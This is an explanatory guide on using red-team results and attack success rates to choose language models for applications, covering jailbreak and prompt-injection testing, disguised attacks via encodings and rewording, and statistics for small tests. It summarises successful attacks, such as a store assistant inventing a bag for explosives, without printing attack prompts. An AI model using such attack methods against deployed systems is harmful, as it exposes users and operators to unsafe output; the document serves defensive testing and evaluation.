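# Using red-team test results to choose and update the language model behind an application

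## What a red-team test of an application produces

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of writing to produce text in reply to text. Most firms that build products on these models do not train their own. They either send their users' messages to a model that another company trains, hosts, changes and eventually withdraws, or download a finished model and run it on their own machines. Shopping assistants, help desks and document search tools commonly work this way.

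Users can sometimes get an application to produce output that its developer has ruled out, such as encouragement of self-harm or the contents of another customer's account. A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to cause such output, usually before release. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. Specialists used to write all the attacks by hand, and many still do, but software can now generate, send and grade hundreds of them in an afternoon. The developer receives a list of attempts with a verdict on each, along with the attack success rate, which is the percentage that succeeded.

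An application can do well on an ordinary quality evaluation and badly on a safety evaluation. Pamela Fox (2025), who works at Microsoft, writes that a quality evaluation measures whether answers are coherent, accurate and useful to the person asking, while a safety evaluation measures whether users can receive, or trick the application into giving, answers that its developer would not be comfortable with.

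### Who controls what

The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and sells access to it. It controls the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour), the safety training that makes the model refuse certain requests, the servers that run it, and the date it is retired, after which it no longer answers requests. The provider also controls which version a model's name refers to. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will keep fixed until retirement, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

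The application developer, the person or firm that builds the product, chooses the model and controls most of what surrounds it. The developer writes the instructions that precede every user message and decides which documents or database rows the application retrieves, which tools it can use, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and the permissions on all of these. The developer also controls filters, which are separate checks that block inputs before they reach the model or outputs after they leave it, though some hosts turn on a filter of their own. Some failures lie entirely on the developer's side, and changing the model would not fix them. For example, NVIDIA reports that one of the major weaknesses it finds in practice is that applications don't correctly enforce each user's read permissions, which lets people reach documents they should never see.

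A developer who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, controls more of the system. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) starts with a team that has released an internal chatbot on such a model and whose security colleagues want to know whether anyone has tested it. The team runs its own servers and nobody can retire its copy of the model, but somebody else still did the model's safety training.

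A red-team test should therefore cover the whole system under test, meaning the model together with the instructions, retrieved documents, tools and filters that the application puts around it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, call roughly this a "product" and use "system" for the product plus its monitoring, staff and users. They recommend testing the assembled product because a safe model can become dangerous once it has tools, and because the product is what attackers face.

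### The path of one attempt

Every attempt starts from an attack goal, the forbidden result that the attacker tries to obtain. For a shop's assistant, one goal might be a reply that encourages violence. Testing tools come with ready-made goals. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* describes a tool that has up to 100 goals for each of four kinds of harmful content and lets developers supply their own. Most developers will need to, because no generic list includes a particular shop's rules about refunds or customer records.

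An attempt is one attacking input together with the system's response to it. Microsoft's tool sends each goal as a plain request and then repeats it in every disguise the developer has selected, such as a text encoding or a rewording by another language model. One goal in each of four categories, with four disguises, makes 20 attempts. These attempts cover only four goals, so a system that is weak on one of them may fail several times for the same reason.

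The input then enters the application. If a filter blocks it, the user gets a fixed notice and the model never receives the text. Otherwise the application gathers any documents it needs, adds them and its own instructions to the user's message, and sends everything to the model. The model's reply is usually partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. The developer can adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature. An output filter may still block the reply.

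The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Microsoft's tool uses a language model as the judge. Microsoft warns that the model's verdicts can vary and can include false positives, and recommends that people review the results before acting on them. The judge also needs a standard, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. The paper also treats a false refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, as a failure of the model, and a test made up only of attacks will not detect one.

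An attack can fail for different reasons. The filter may have caught it, or the model may have refused. The model may also have failed to decode a disguised request and replied about something else, in which case a weak model gets the same score as a careful one. Or the request may have timed out. Tools differ in how they count timeouts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* describes a success rate that excludes attempts ending in errors. The developer needs a good log to tell these outcomes apart afterwards.

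| What the log must keep | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Attack goal and its category | Count goals separately from attempts |
| Exact wording of the input | Repeat the same attempt on another model |
| Full response, including any filter notice | Correct a wrong verdict; tell a blocked input from a refusal |
| Model identifier (the snapshot behind any alias) and host | Tie the result to one version |
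| Settings: instructions, temperature, filters, retrieved documents | Rebuild the system under test |
| Date and time | Match a change in results to a change by the provider |
| Verdict, with the judge's reason | Grade again under a stricter or looser standard |

The sample entry in Microsoft's documentation covers about half of this. It includes the disguise, the harm category, the conversation, the verdict and a reason. Developers have to add fields for the model's version, its settings and the time. The entry also shows why the full response matters. The judge marked the attack as failed because it detected a refusal. But the attacking input is a question about the contents of a meeting-notes file, and in the decoded reply the assistant apologizes for having no access to such files. If a developer gives the assistant a file-reading tool, it may no longer pass the test, even with the same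 model.

From the log comes the summary figure. Microsoft defines the attack success rate over attempts:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Other testers count goals. If each goal gets one attempt, counting goals or attempts gives the same result, the one-try rate. If each goal gets K attempts, a tester can report the any-of-K rate, which is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. This rate is never lower than the average over attempts. It is not always clear which rate a report uses. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a test in which a software agent ran 674 attacks for 68 goals against one of Meta's open models, with a success rate of 85%. It is unclear from the article whether that means about 58 of the goals or about 573 of the attacks.

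### A test of a shopping assistant

Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app*, ran a small red-team test on her own sample application, an assistant that answers questions about the products of a fictional outdoor-equipment store. The application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a product database with the user's question and sends the best-matching rows to the model, along with an instruction to help customers find products. Fox tested whether the added rows and instruction would weaken the models' safety training.

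Fox ran Microsoft's automated tool against the same application on three models. The attack success rate was 0% with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, hosted on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It was 2% with llama3.1:8b, a much smaller model from Meta, and 12.5% with hermes3:3b, which she picked because it is described as "neutrally-aligned". The last two models ran locally through a program called Ollama.

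She gives counts only for hermes3:3b:

| Harm category | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and unfairness | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Self-harm | 5 of 16 | 31.25% |
| Sexual content | 1 of 12 | 8.33% |
| Violence | 1 of 12 | 8.33% |
| All | 7 of 56 | 12.5% |

Self-harm accounts for five of the seven successes. Fox infers that the model's safety training, if it had any, included less material on that subject. This is a guess, because each category had so few attempts. The average success rate of 12.5% doesn't describe any of the four rows well. Sorted by the effort they require, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 24 attempts with simple text encodings, 2 of 16 with rewording by a language model, and 3 of 16 with rewording and an encoding combined.

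From those counts, we can also estimate roughly how many goals the test used. The 16 rewordings came from a single method, and the tool applies each method to every goal, so there were probably 16 goals, four in each category. (The 24 simple encodings do not divide evenly by 16, so some attempts must be missing, and Fox does not explain the gap.) If so, the five self-harm successes came from two to four goals. With one more goal each for sexual content and violence, hermes3:3b failed at least once on four to six of the 16 goals, so the same log that supports the 12.5% figure also supports a figure of 25% to 37.5% when counted by goal.

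The post doesn't give the number of attempts for the other two models. Fifty-six each is a fair assumption, because Fox presumably ran the same scan each time, and one success in 56 is 1.8%, which rounds to the 2% she reports for llama3.1:8b. Anyone who uses that number in a calculation with the 0% or the 2% has to state that it is an assumption.

Fox's examples show how the retrieved product data shaped the failures. In one successful attack, hermes3:3b invented a duffel bag for carrying explosive materials and described it like a store listing. Fox remarks that a shop would dislike this more than a generic bad answer. A test of the model alone would have missed it. In another, the assistant answered a question about making a gun by recommending a GPS navigator, and added that the device was not suitable for the purpose. The judge counted this as a successful attack; otherwise, the attack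 success rate would have been 6 of 56, or 10.7%.

All three models date from 2024, so their rates are no guide to those of current models. The size and structure of the test are still typical of what an application developer has to work with. Microsoft's tool generates 40 attack prompts by default, and a workshop exercise in Microsoft's *Task 01* uses 20. Specialist firms run much larger tests. Oathout and colleagues, writing for Scale AI, report results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model produced violations in 44% of cases, and every closed frontier model did so in under 16%. Fox writes that she would run a much more comprehensive scan before putting a new model into production.

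### The filter behind the 0%

Fox's test compared a model with a content filter against two models without one, so her three rates are not a ranking of the models. Azure filters both the user's message and the reply for the models it hosts, and Fox reports that this filter caught many of the attacks on gpt-4o-mini. She mentions no such filter around the two local models.

She expects that gpt-4o-mini would also have scored 0% without Azure's filter because of its safety training. She may well be right, but she did not test this or report how many attacks the filter stopped. If it stopped 50 of the 56, the 0% result shows only that the model itself withstood six. A reader with a log of the full responses could count the blocked attacks, because the application returns a recognisable notice whenever the filter intervenes.

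Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both as deployed and one at a time, because a strong safeguard can hide the failures of a weak one. They add that a filter and a model that reject and miss the same harms may work no better together than either does alone. For Fox's store, this would mean running gpt-4o-mini without the filter and hermes3:3b with one. Fox says she would try the second next if she ever wanted to use hermes3:3b in production, and she hopes it would bring the rate near zero.

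The 0% is still useful to a shop that intends to run gpt-4o-mini on Azure with the filter on, because it is a result for the system the shop will operate. It no longer applies once the shop moves the model to another host or the host changes the filter.

### The decisions the results must serve

Microsoft recommends running its tool when a developer picks, upgrades or fine-tunes a model, and before the application goes live. The developer needs different information from the results each time.

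Whether to launch depends on the test results for the complete system, with its filters on and its real tools connected, and on which goals the attackers reached. A team that might have accepted an overall attack success rate of 12.5% could decide not to launch because 5 of 16 attacks with self-harm goals succeeded.

Choosing between models requires testing each one with the same attacks in the same application setup. It also requires counting how often each model refuses legitimate requests, because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%.

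Developers often have to decide whether to accept a new version on the provider's schedule, when an alias moves or a retirement date approaches. To find each new failure, a test case that the old version passed and the new version fails, the developer needs the old result of every attempt. A developer who had kept only the figure of 12.5% for hermes3:3b, and got 12.5% again from its successor, could not tell whether the same seven attacks had succeeded. Many teams will also want a release gate, a written rule that blocks the change until the new version achieves stated test results.

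## When two attack success rates can be compared

Before running any tests, a developer choosing between two models can usually find attack success rates for both in the providers' documents, public rankings and security firms' reports. These rates often measure different things, and when they do, the lower rate is not evidence of a safer model.

### One failure and a failure rate

A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible. When hermes3:3b invented a duffel bag for carrying explosives, Fox knew that her store assistant could produce such a listing. She could act on that without knowing the attack success rate or how another model would have replied, as long as the response broke one of the shop's rules.

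An attack success rate estimates how often a model fails under attack, including in attempts nobody has made yet. It depends on the goals, the attack method, the number of tries per goal and the definition of success, and changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that one successful jailbreak (an input designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) does not establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes. Two models that have each failed once may therefore fail at very different rates.

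### What the two rates must have in common

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when a comparison of rates is justified. It starts with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the two percentages to estimate survival in a wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one, the percentages would estimate different quantities, and adding more patients would not make them comparable.

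The paper gives two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, do not meet this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test must capture the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

To pin the quantity down, a tester has to specify three things:

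- the success criteria, meaning exactly which responses count as undesirable
- the distribution of goals, meaning which forbidden requests the test items stand for and in what proportions
- the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows, which methods the attacker uses and with what resources

The tester must also state how the results of single attempts combine into a result for each goal. A precise definition is not enough, because, as the paper notes, a tester could define an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

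Running the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a provider has trained its new model on the test items, the test no longer measures the same thing on the old and new versions. An application that serves English and French speakers needs different test items in each language, but the two results can still be comparable if they use the same definition of a violation.

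### How the number of tries changes the rate

Suppose that an attack on a certain goal succeeds with probability p at each try. A single try then fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If every goal has the same p, this is also the any-of-K rate that a tester should expect. The rate grows quickly even when p is small:

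| Success at one try (p) | Within 10 tries | Within 90 tries | Within 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.0% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack, which samples many responses under different settings, and 0.31 for an established method that searches for text to append to a request. They concluded that their attack was more effective. But they had generated only one response per goal for the older method and 392 for their own (eight under each of 49 settings). They then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and counted the goal as achieved if that response succeeded. So they compared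 the success rate of a single try with something very close to the rate at which at least one of 392 tries succeeds. Their attack may still be more effective, but we can't conclude that from these two rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment, generating 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more prompts had a small chance of success on each try, and 49 tries were often enough to produce one. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from combining varied responses with many tries.

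They also tested what an attacker could achieve without an attack method. They took 160 prompts from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best method in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but a tester who reports an any-of-50 rate for an attack method should still report the any-of-50 rate for simple repetition. The 83% result shows how the counting method affects a success rate, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how easily a current model gives way.

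A change in the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another older open model. One repeatedly reworded the request, with up to 25 responses per goal, and succeeded on 64% of goals. The other wrapped the request in a story, with a single response, and succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. They had also reduced how many separate searches the rewording attack could make, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. They did not find a change in the order of the *models*, but Conley and Chang (2026) did in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco. The models ranked differently in their single-message tests than in their tests with a longer conversation.

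Real results often depart from the formula, so it can't reliably convert one published rate into another. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan ran a benchmark of prompt injections, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model will process. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives about 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100. The 100-try figure is far too high, probably because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. A developer who has a one-try rate for one model and an any-of-100 rate for another should look for a matching figure or leave the pair out.

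### Test items that are not violations

Two attack success rates can be based on the same prompts and the same number of tries and still be poor measures of safety, because the prompts may be harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large providers, with ten prompts in each of 16 categories. They reported success rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B even without a jailbreak, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and attributed many of these successes to harmless prompts rather than unsafe models. In the adult-content category, for example, one prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model can answer both without violating any reasonable reading of the policies.

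They went through the ten prompts on "political activities" one by one and compared them with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time:

| If the model complies, the answer is | Prompts |
|---|---|
| a clear violation | 1 |
| borderline | 7 |
| clearly not a violation | 2 |

Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate. A model that replies "yes, tell me more about the campaign" has produced no campaign material, yet a judge may count the reply as a success. Only one of the ten prompts was a clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. A model that refused that prompt and answered the other nine could score 90% in this category without a clear violation. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political activities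 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

The 0.83 from the repetition experiment has the same weakness because it used the same 160 prompts. It still shows how 50 tries affect a rate, but some of the 83% must be answers to questions that any model may answer.

Whether an item is valid also depends on whose rules apply. A shop may not mind if its assistant drafts a campaign speech, except that the reply is off-topic, but it would care a great deal if the assistant promised a refund that its terms exclude. Public test sets include the first item but not the second. A developer can check the items behind a published rate in an hour by reading twenty or thirty of them and judging whether a helpful answer to each would break one of the application's rules.

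Comparisons between categories have a similar problem, because nobody has calibrated the prompts so that those on crime are as hard to refuse as those on adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. This is another reason for caution about Fox's inference from her self-harm results. Categories can be compared if the prompts in each are a fair sample of what real users send, because the rates then measure how often the system fails in actual use.

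Finally, the judge can change an attack success rate even when every response stays the same. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports this for automated testing tools.

### Figures in system cards and vendor reports

Large providers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested the model and what they found. These cards have become more detailed, and readers can now make many of the mistakes described above themselves.

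Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions sit in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% within 15 tries. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 tries. At the same number of tries, Sol's rate is ten times Opus 5's. Comparing Sol's 15-try rate with Opus 5's one-try rate would inflate that ratio to a hundred.

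Models can rank differently on different tests in the same card. On that benchmark Opus 5 did better than two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 (5.9% within 15 tries) and Mythos 5 (2.6%). In another evaluation, run without safeguards, Anthropic reports 3.70% for Opus 5, 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, so Sonnet 5 did best and Mythos 5 did far worse than the other two. All three were tested with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Extended thinking raised the rate of the older Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% but slightly lowered that of Opus 5, from 4.30% to 3.70%. A developer who plans to switch thinking off to save money should read the figures measured without it.

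What the model is connected to can matter more than any of this. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could quote any of these figures as the attack success rate for Opus 4.6.

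A rate also reflects the strength of the attacker. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained, attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. If one firm tests a model with a few contractors and another tests a rival model with a trained automated attacker, the difference between their rates may have little to do with the models.

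Testers also select attacks because they worked on a particular model, which biases the comparison. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests under instructions to get past GPT models, so lower scores are expected for earlier models and do not represent ordinary traffic. Some of Astra's lead on such prompts may come from this selection. Training on the test prompts would also distort the scores, and OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that produced no training data. When a developer compares Astra with another company's model, attacks tuned against GPT models may fail on the other model simply because nobody tuned them against it.

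OpenAI adds several warnings that apply to most cards. It ran the jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production. The scores it shows for older models may come from later versions of those models, and they should generally not be compared with scores in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test sets have changed since. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI averages over queries and reports that the model resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. For conversations with an adaptive attacker, the model gets credit for *n* attempts only if it withstands every one, so these percentages should not be compared with the per-query averages.

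### A public ranking as a test case

Rankings look like the answer to these difficulties, since one organisation tests every model. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* is a prominent one. 0DIN pays security researchers for attacks that work on language models, turns them into automated tests that it calls probes, and runs these against models from many providers. On 26 July 2026 its five most vulnerable models were:

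| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 864 of 1,385 probes | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 639 of 1,385 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 | 617 of 1,697 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 492 of 1,385 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 477 of 1,385 | 34% |

GPT-5.6 ranks above GPT-5.4, with an attack success rate of 36.4% against 35.5% before rounding, but 0DIN ran 312 more probes on GPT-5.6. The ranking gives only totals, but the 1,385 probes run on GPT-5.4 were probably all among the 1,697 run on GPT-5.6. If so, GPT-5.6 failed 305 of the shared probes (22.0%) if all 312 extra attacks succeeded, and 617 (44.5%) if none did. GPT-5.4's 35.5% is well inside that range, so we would need the results for each probe to tell which model did worse on the same attacks. The comparison between Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 is more reliable because the number of probes is the same and the rates differ by 27 percentage points.

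The averages are even harder to compare. 0DIN gave a mean success rate of 18.0% over 22 models in July and 7.2% over 26 models by 10 September. The drop may partly reflect a change in which models were ranked, rather than progress in safety. The entry for GPT-5.4 was unchanged at 492 of 1,385, and it now ranked first. The other four models in the July table were no longer in the top five, even though the fifth-ranked model's rate was only 14%. Either 0DIN had dropped them from the ranking or their rates had fallen steeply. Removing those four models from the July list would by itself lower the average from 18% to about 12%. The September top five also mixed tests of three sizes, with 1,385, 1,598 and 1,683 probes.

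How the probes are selected also affects the comparison. Figueroa (2025), in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*, explains that 0DIN tries each submitted attack on all the models in its programme and pays for it if it scores at least 70% on any of them. Every probe has therefore already worked on at least one model. Models that researchers have attacked for months have probably contributed more probes than a model released last week, which would make the newer model look safer by comparison. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* also requires an attack to affect at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because 0DIN finds those three too willing to break content policies. If the same rule governs the probes, Grok's 34% in the September table leaves out attacks that work only on Grok.

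0DIN publishes more than one number for a single model. Its page on Claude Opus 4.6 shows what 0DIN labels an average success rate of 5.47% and a score of 8.5%. Anyone who copies a figure from such a page should also copy its label and the date.

The ranking still has some value. Its attacks come from people who were trying to break real models, and 0DIN shows the counts behind its percentages, which readers need to notice the difference in probes. But the ranking covers models rather than finished applications.

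### Deciding whether a published figure may inform the choice

A developer can put these questions to any pair of published rates:

1. Would the responses that count as successes break a rule of this application?
2. Do both rates count goals, or both count attempts, and with the same number of tries?
3. Did both models face the same test items and an equally strong attacker?
4. Did the testers select or tune the attacks against one of the models, or could a provider have trained on them?
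5. Do the model version, the thinking mode and the filters match what the application will use?
6. Does the test resemble the application's work, for example in reading outside documents, using tools or holding long conversations?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no or unknown, the developer should not compare the two numbers. The same problem with any of the last three is less serious. A large gap may still mean something, but it will not be the same size in the application.

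The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries are fairly comparable, since they come from the same benchmark and allow the same number of tries. They would be useful to a firm whose assistant reads incoming email, where strangers can plant instructions. Fox's store assistant reads only the shop's own product table, so resistance to indirect prompt injection should matter little in her choice unless outside sellers write the product descriptions.

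Published figures are good enough for making a shortlist. A developer with ten candidate models and time to test three can drop any that do much worse than the others in the same table, with a small risk of dropping a good one. A difference of a few percentage points is not enough reason to drop a model.

Published results also help a developer decide what to test. If a card reports a much higher rate for graphical interfaces than for coding, a developer whose assistant will click through web pages should write more test cases for that. If the models ranked differently in Cisco's longer conversations, a chatbot that remembers earlier messages needs tests with several turns. When a report includes a successful attack, the developer can run it against the application, and a single success is enough to show that something needs fixing.

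## What a small number of attacks can show

A developer who has narrowed the choice to two or three models will usually test each one inside the application with a few dozen attacks. Repeating the test with the same number of attacks would give somewhat different counts of successful attacks, because the attacks would be worded differently and the models' replies are partly random. The developer wants to know the true attack success rate, which is the rate over an unlimited number of attacks of the same kind, but a small test can only narrow the range where that rate can lie.

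If each model faced 56 attempts, attacks on Fox's store assistant succeeded 0 times with gpt-4o-mini, once with llama3.1:8b and 7 times with hermes3:3b. The calculations below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. They also start by treating the 56 attempts as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide.

### Zero successes in 56

If the true success rate of attacks is p, the probability that 56 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^56. That is 57% for a true rate of 1%, 32% for 2%, 5.7% for 5% and 0.3% for 10%. A test of this size will therefore often record no successful attacks even when one in fifty succeeds on average.

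To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set the probability to 5% and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/56) ≈ 5.2%

The 5.2% figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound and gives 5.4% here.

The 0% result for gpt-4o-mini does not rule out a true rate of about one in twenty. A shop that expects 1,000 such attacks a year cannot rule out 50 successful attacks on this evidence. The true rate may also be far lower, say 0.01%, which would have given the same test result.

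### Intervals for the three models

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact version for counts of successes and failures. It includes every rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

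We can check the interval for llama3.1:8b by hand. At a true rate of 9.6%, the probability of no success in 56 attempts is about 0.4% and the probability of exactly one is about 2.1%. These add up to 2.5%, so 9.6% is the upper end of the interval. At a true rate of 0.05%, the probability of at least one success is 2.5%, so 0.05% is the lower end. For hermes3:3b, the probability of seven or more successes is 2.5% at a true rate of 5.2%, and the probability of seven or fewer is 2.5% at a true rate of 24.1%.

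To calculate a credible interval, the developer starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The developer can then say that the true rate lies in the interval with 95% probability, which many people wrongly say of a confidence interval. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, S successes in N attempts lead to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, from which any statistics package can calculate the interval.

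| Successes | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Credible interval, uniform prior | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 56 | 0% to 6.4% | 0% to 6.4% | 0.04% to 6.3% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 56 | 0.05% to 9.6% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% to 9.4% | −1.7% to 5.3% |
| 7 of 56 | 5.2% to 24.1% | 6.2% to 23.6% | 6.3% to 23.7% | 3.8% to 21.2% |

(The upper limit for zero successes is 6.4% here rather than 5.2% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on that side.) The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well for small tests, and it fits in a spreadsheet cell:

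[S + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(S(N − S)/N + 0.96)] ÷ (N + 3.84)

Three of the four methods nearly agree. Under any of those three, the true rate for hermes3:3b could be 7% or 22%, and the true rate for llama3.1:8b, reported as 2%, could be 9%.

Success rates for single categories are even less certain because each category has fewer attempts. On hermes3:3b, 5 of 16 self-harm attacks succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59% for the success rate. None of the 16 hate and unfairness attacks succeeded, but the interval still extends to 21%.

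### The case against the normal approximation

The last column of the table comes from the formula most people learn first: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ N). The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

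The table shows two of the failures they describe. When no attacks succeed, the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies certainty. When one attack succeeds, the interval includes negative rates.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates to measure how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, which should be 95% of the time. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). That made 80,000 tests, and they repeated the whole simulation five times. At 100 items, the normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which a program builds by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and credible intervals came close to 95% even in the smallest tests. The exact interval always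 contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary.

In red-team tests, the normal formula's shortfall can exceed this simulation's 2.5 percentage points, because true rates tend to lie near zero, where the formula is least accurate. If a system has a true rate of 2% and each test makes 56 attempts, no attack succeeds in 32% of tests. In those tests the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 68% of the time.

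Arawjo (2026) ran a larger set of simulations, with pass rates from 2% to 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* presents evalstats, a free program that chooses a statistical method to suit the size and type of a test, based on results from tests of 15 to 100 items. At 50 items, the normal interval contained the true rate 87.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.2%. In the least favourable setting, coverage was 16.6% for the normal interval and 90.8% for Wilson. The credible interval with a uniform prior averaged 94.9% but fell to 81.0% in its worst setting, so Wilson is the safer default for a single rate. The program gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude two of Fox's four categories, as they had 12 attempts each.

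Bowyer and colleagues also consider the objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary. They use a uniform prior so that the data determine the result, and they show that a prior that doesn't match reality mostly makes the intervals too wide and matters less as the test grows. A developer could claim a narrower interval by choosing a prior that assumes well-known models rarely fail. That assumption would build the hoped-for answer into the calculation, so it needs evidence from earlier tests of the same application.

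Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the title suggests. They accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of items, and Miller's examples mostly have between 2,500 and 10,000. They decline to name an exact size at which the formula becomes safe. A developer can use the Wilson interval for tests of any size, since it is no worse than the normal formula on large ones.

### Comparing two models

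Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two models differ. Fisher's exact test addresses that directly. Attacks on gpt-4o-mini and hermes3:3b succeeded 7 times in 112 attempts. If both systems were equally vulnerable, those seven successes would be scattered at random over the 112 attempts, and the probability that all seven landed on hermes3:3b would be

56/112 × 55/111 × 54/110 × 53/109 × 52/108 × 51/107 × 50/106 ≈ 0.0064

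Adding the equally extreme case in which all seven occur on gpt-4o-mini gives a p-value of 0.013. This is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally treat p-values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

The Bayesian alternative is to draw many pairs of rates from the two models' Beta distributions and count how often the first model's rate is higher. This gives the probability that the first model is worse, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

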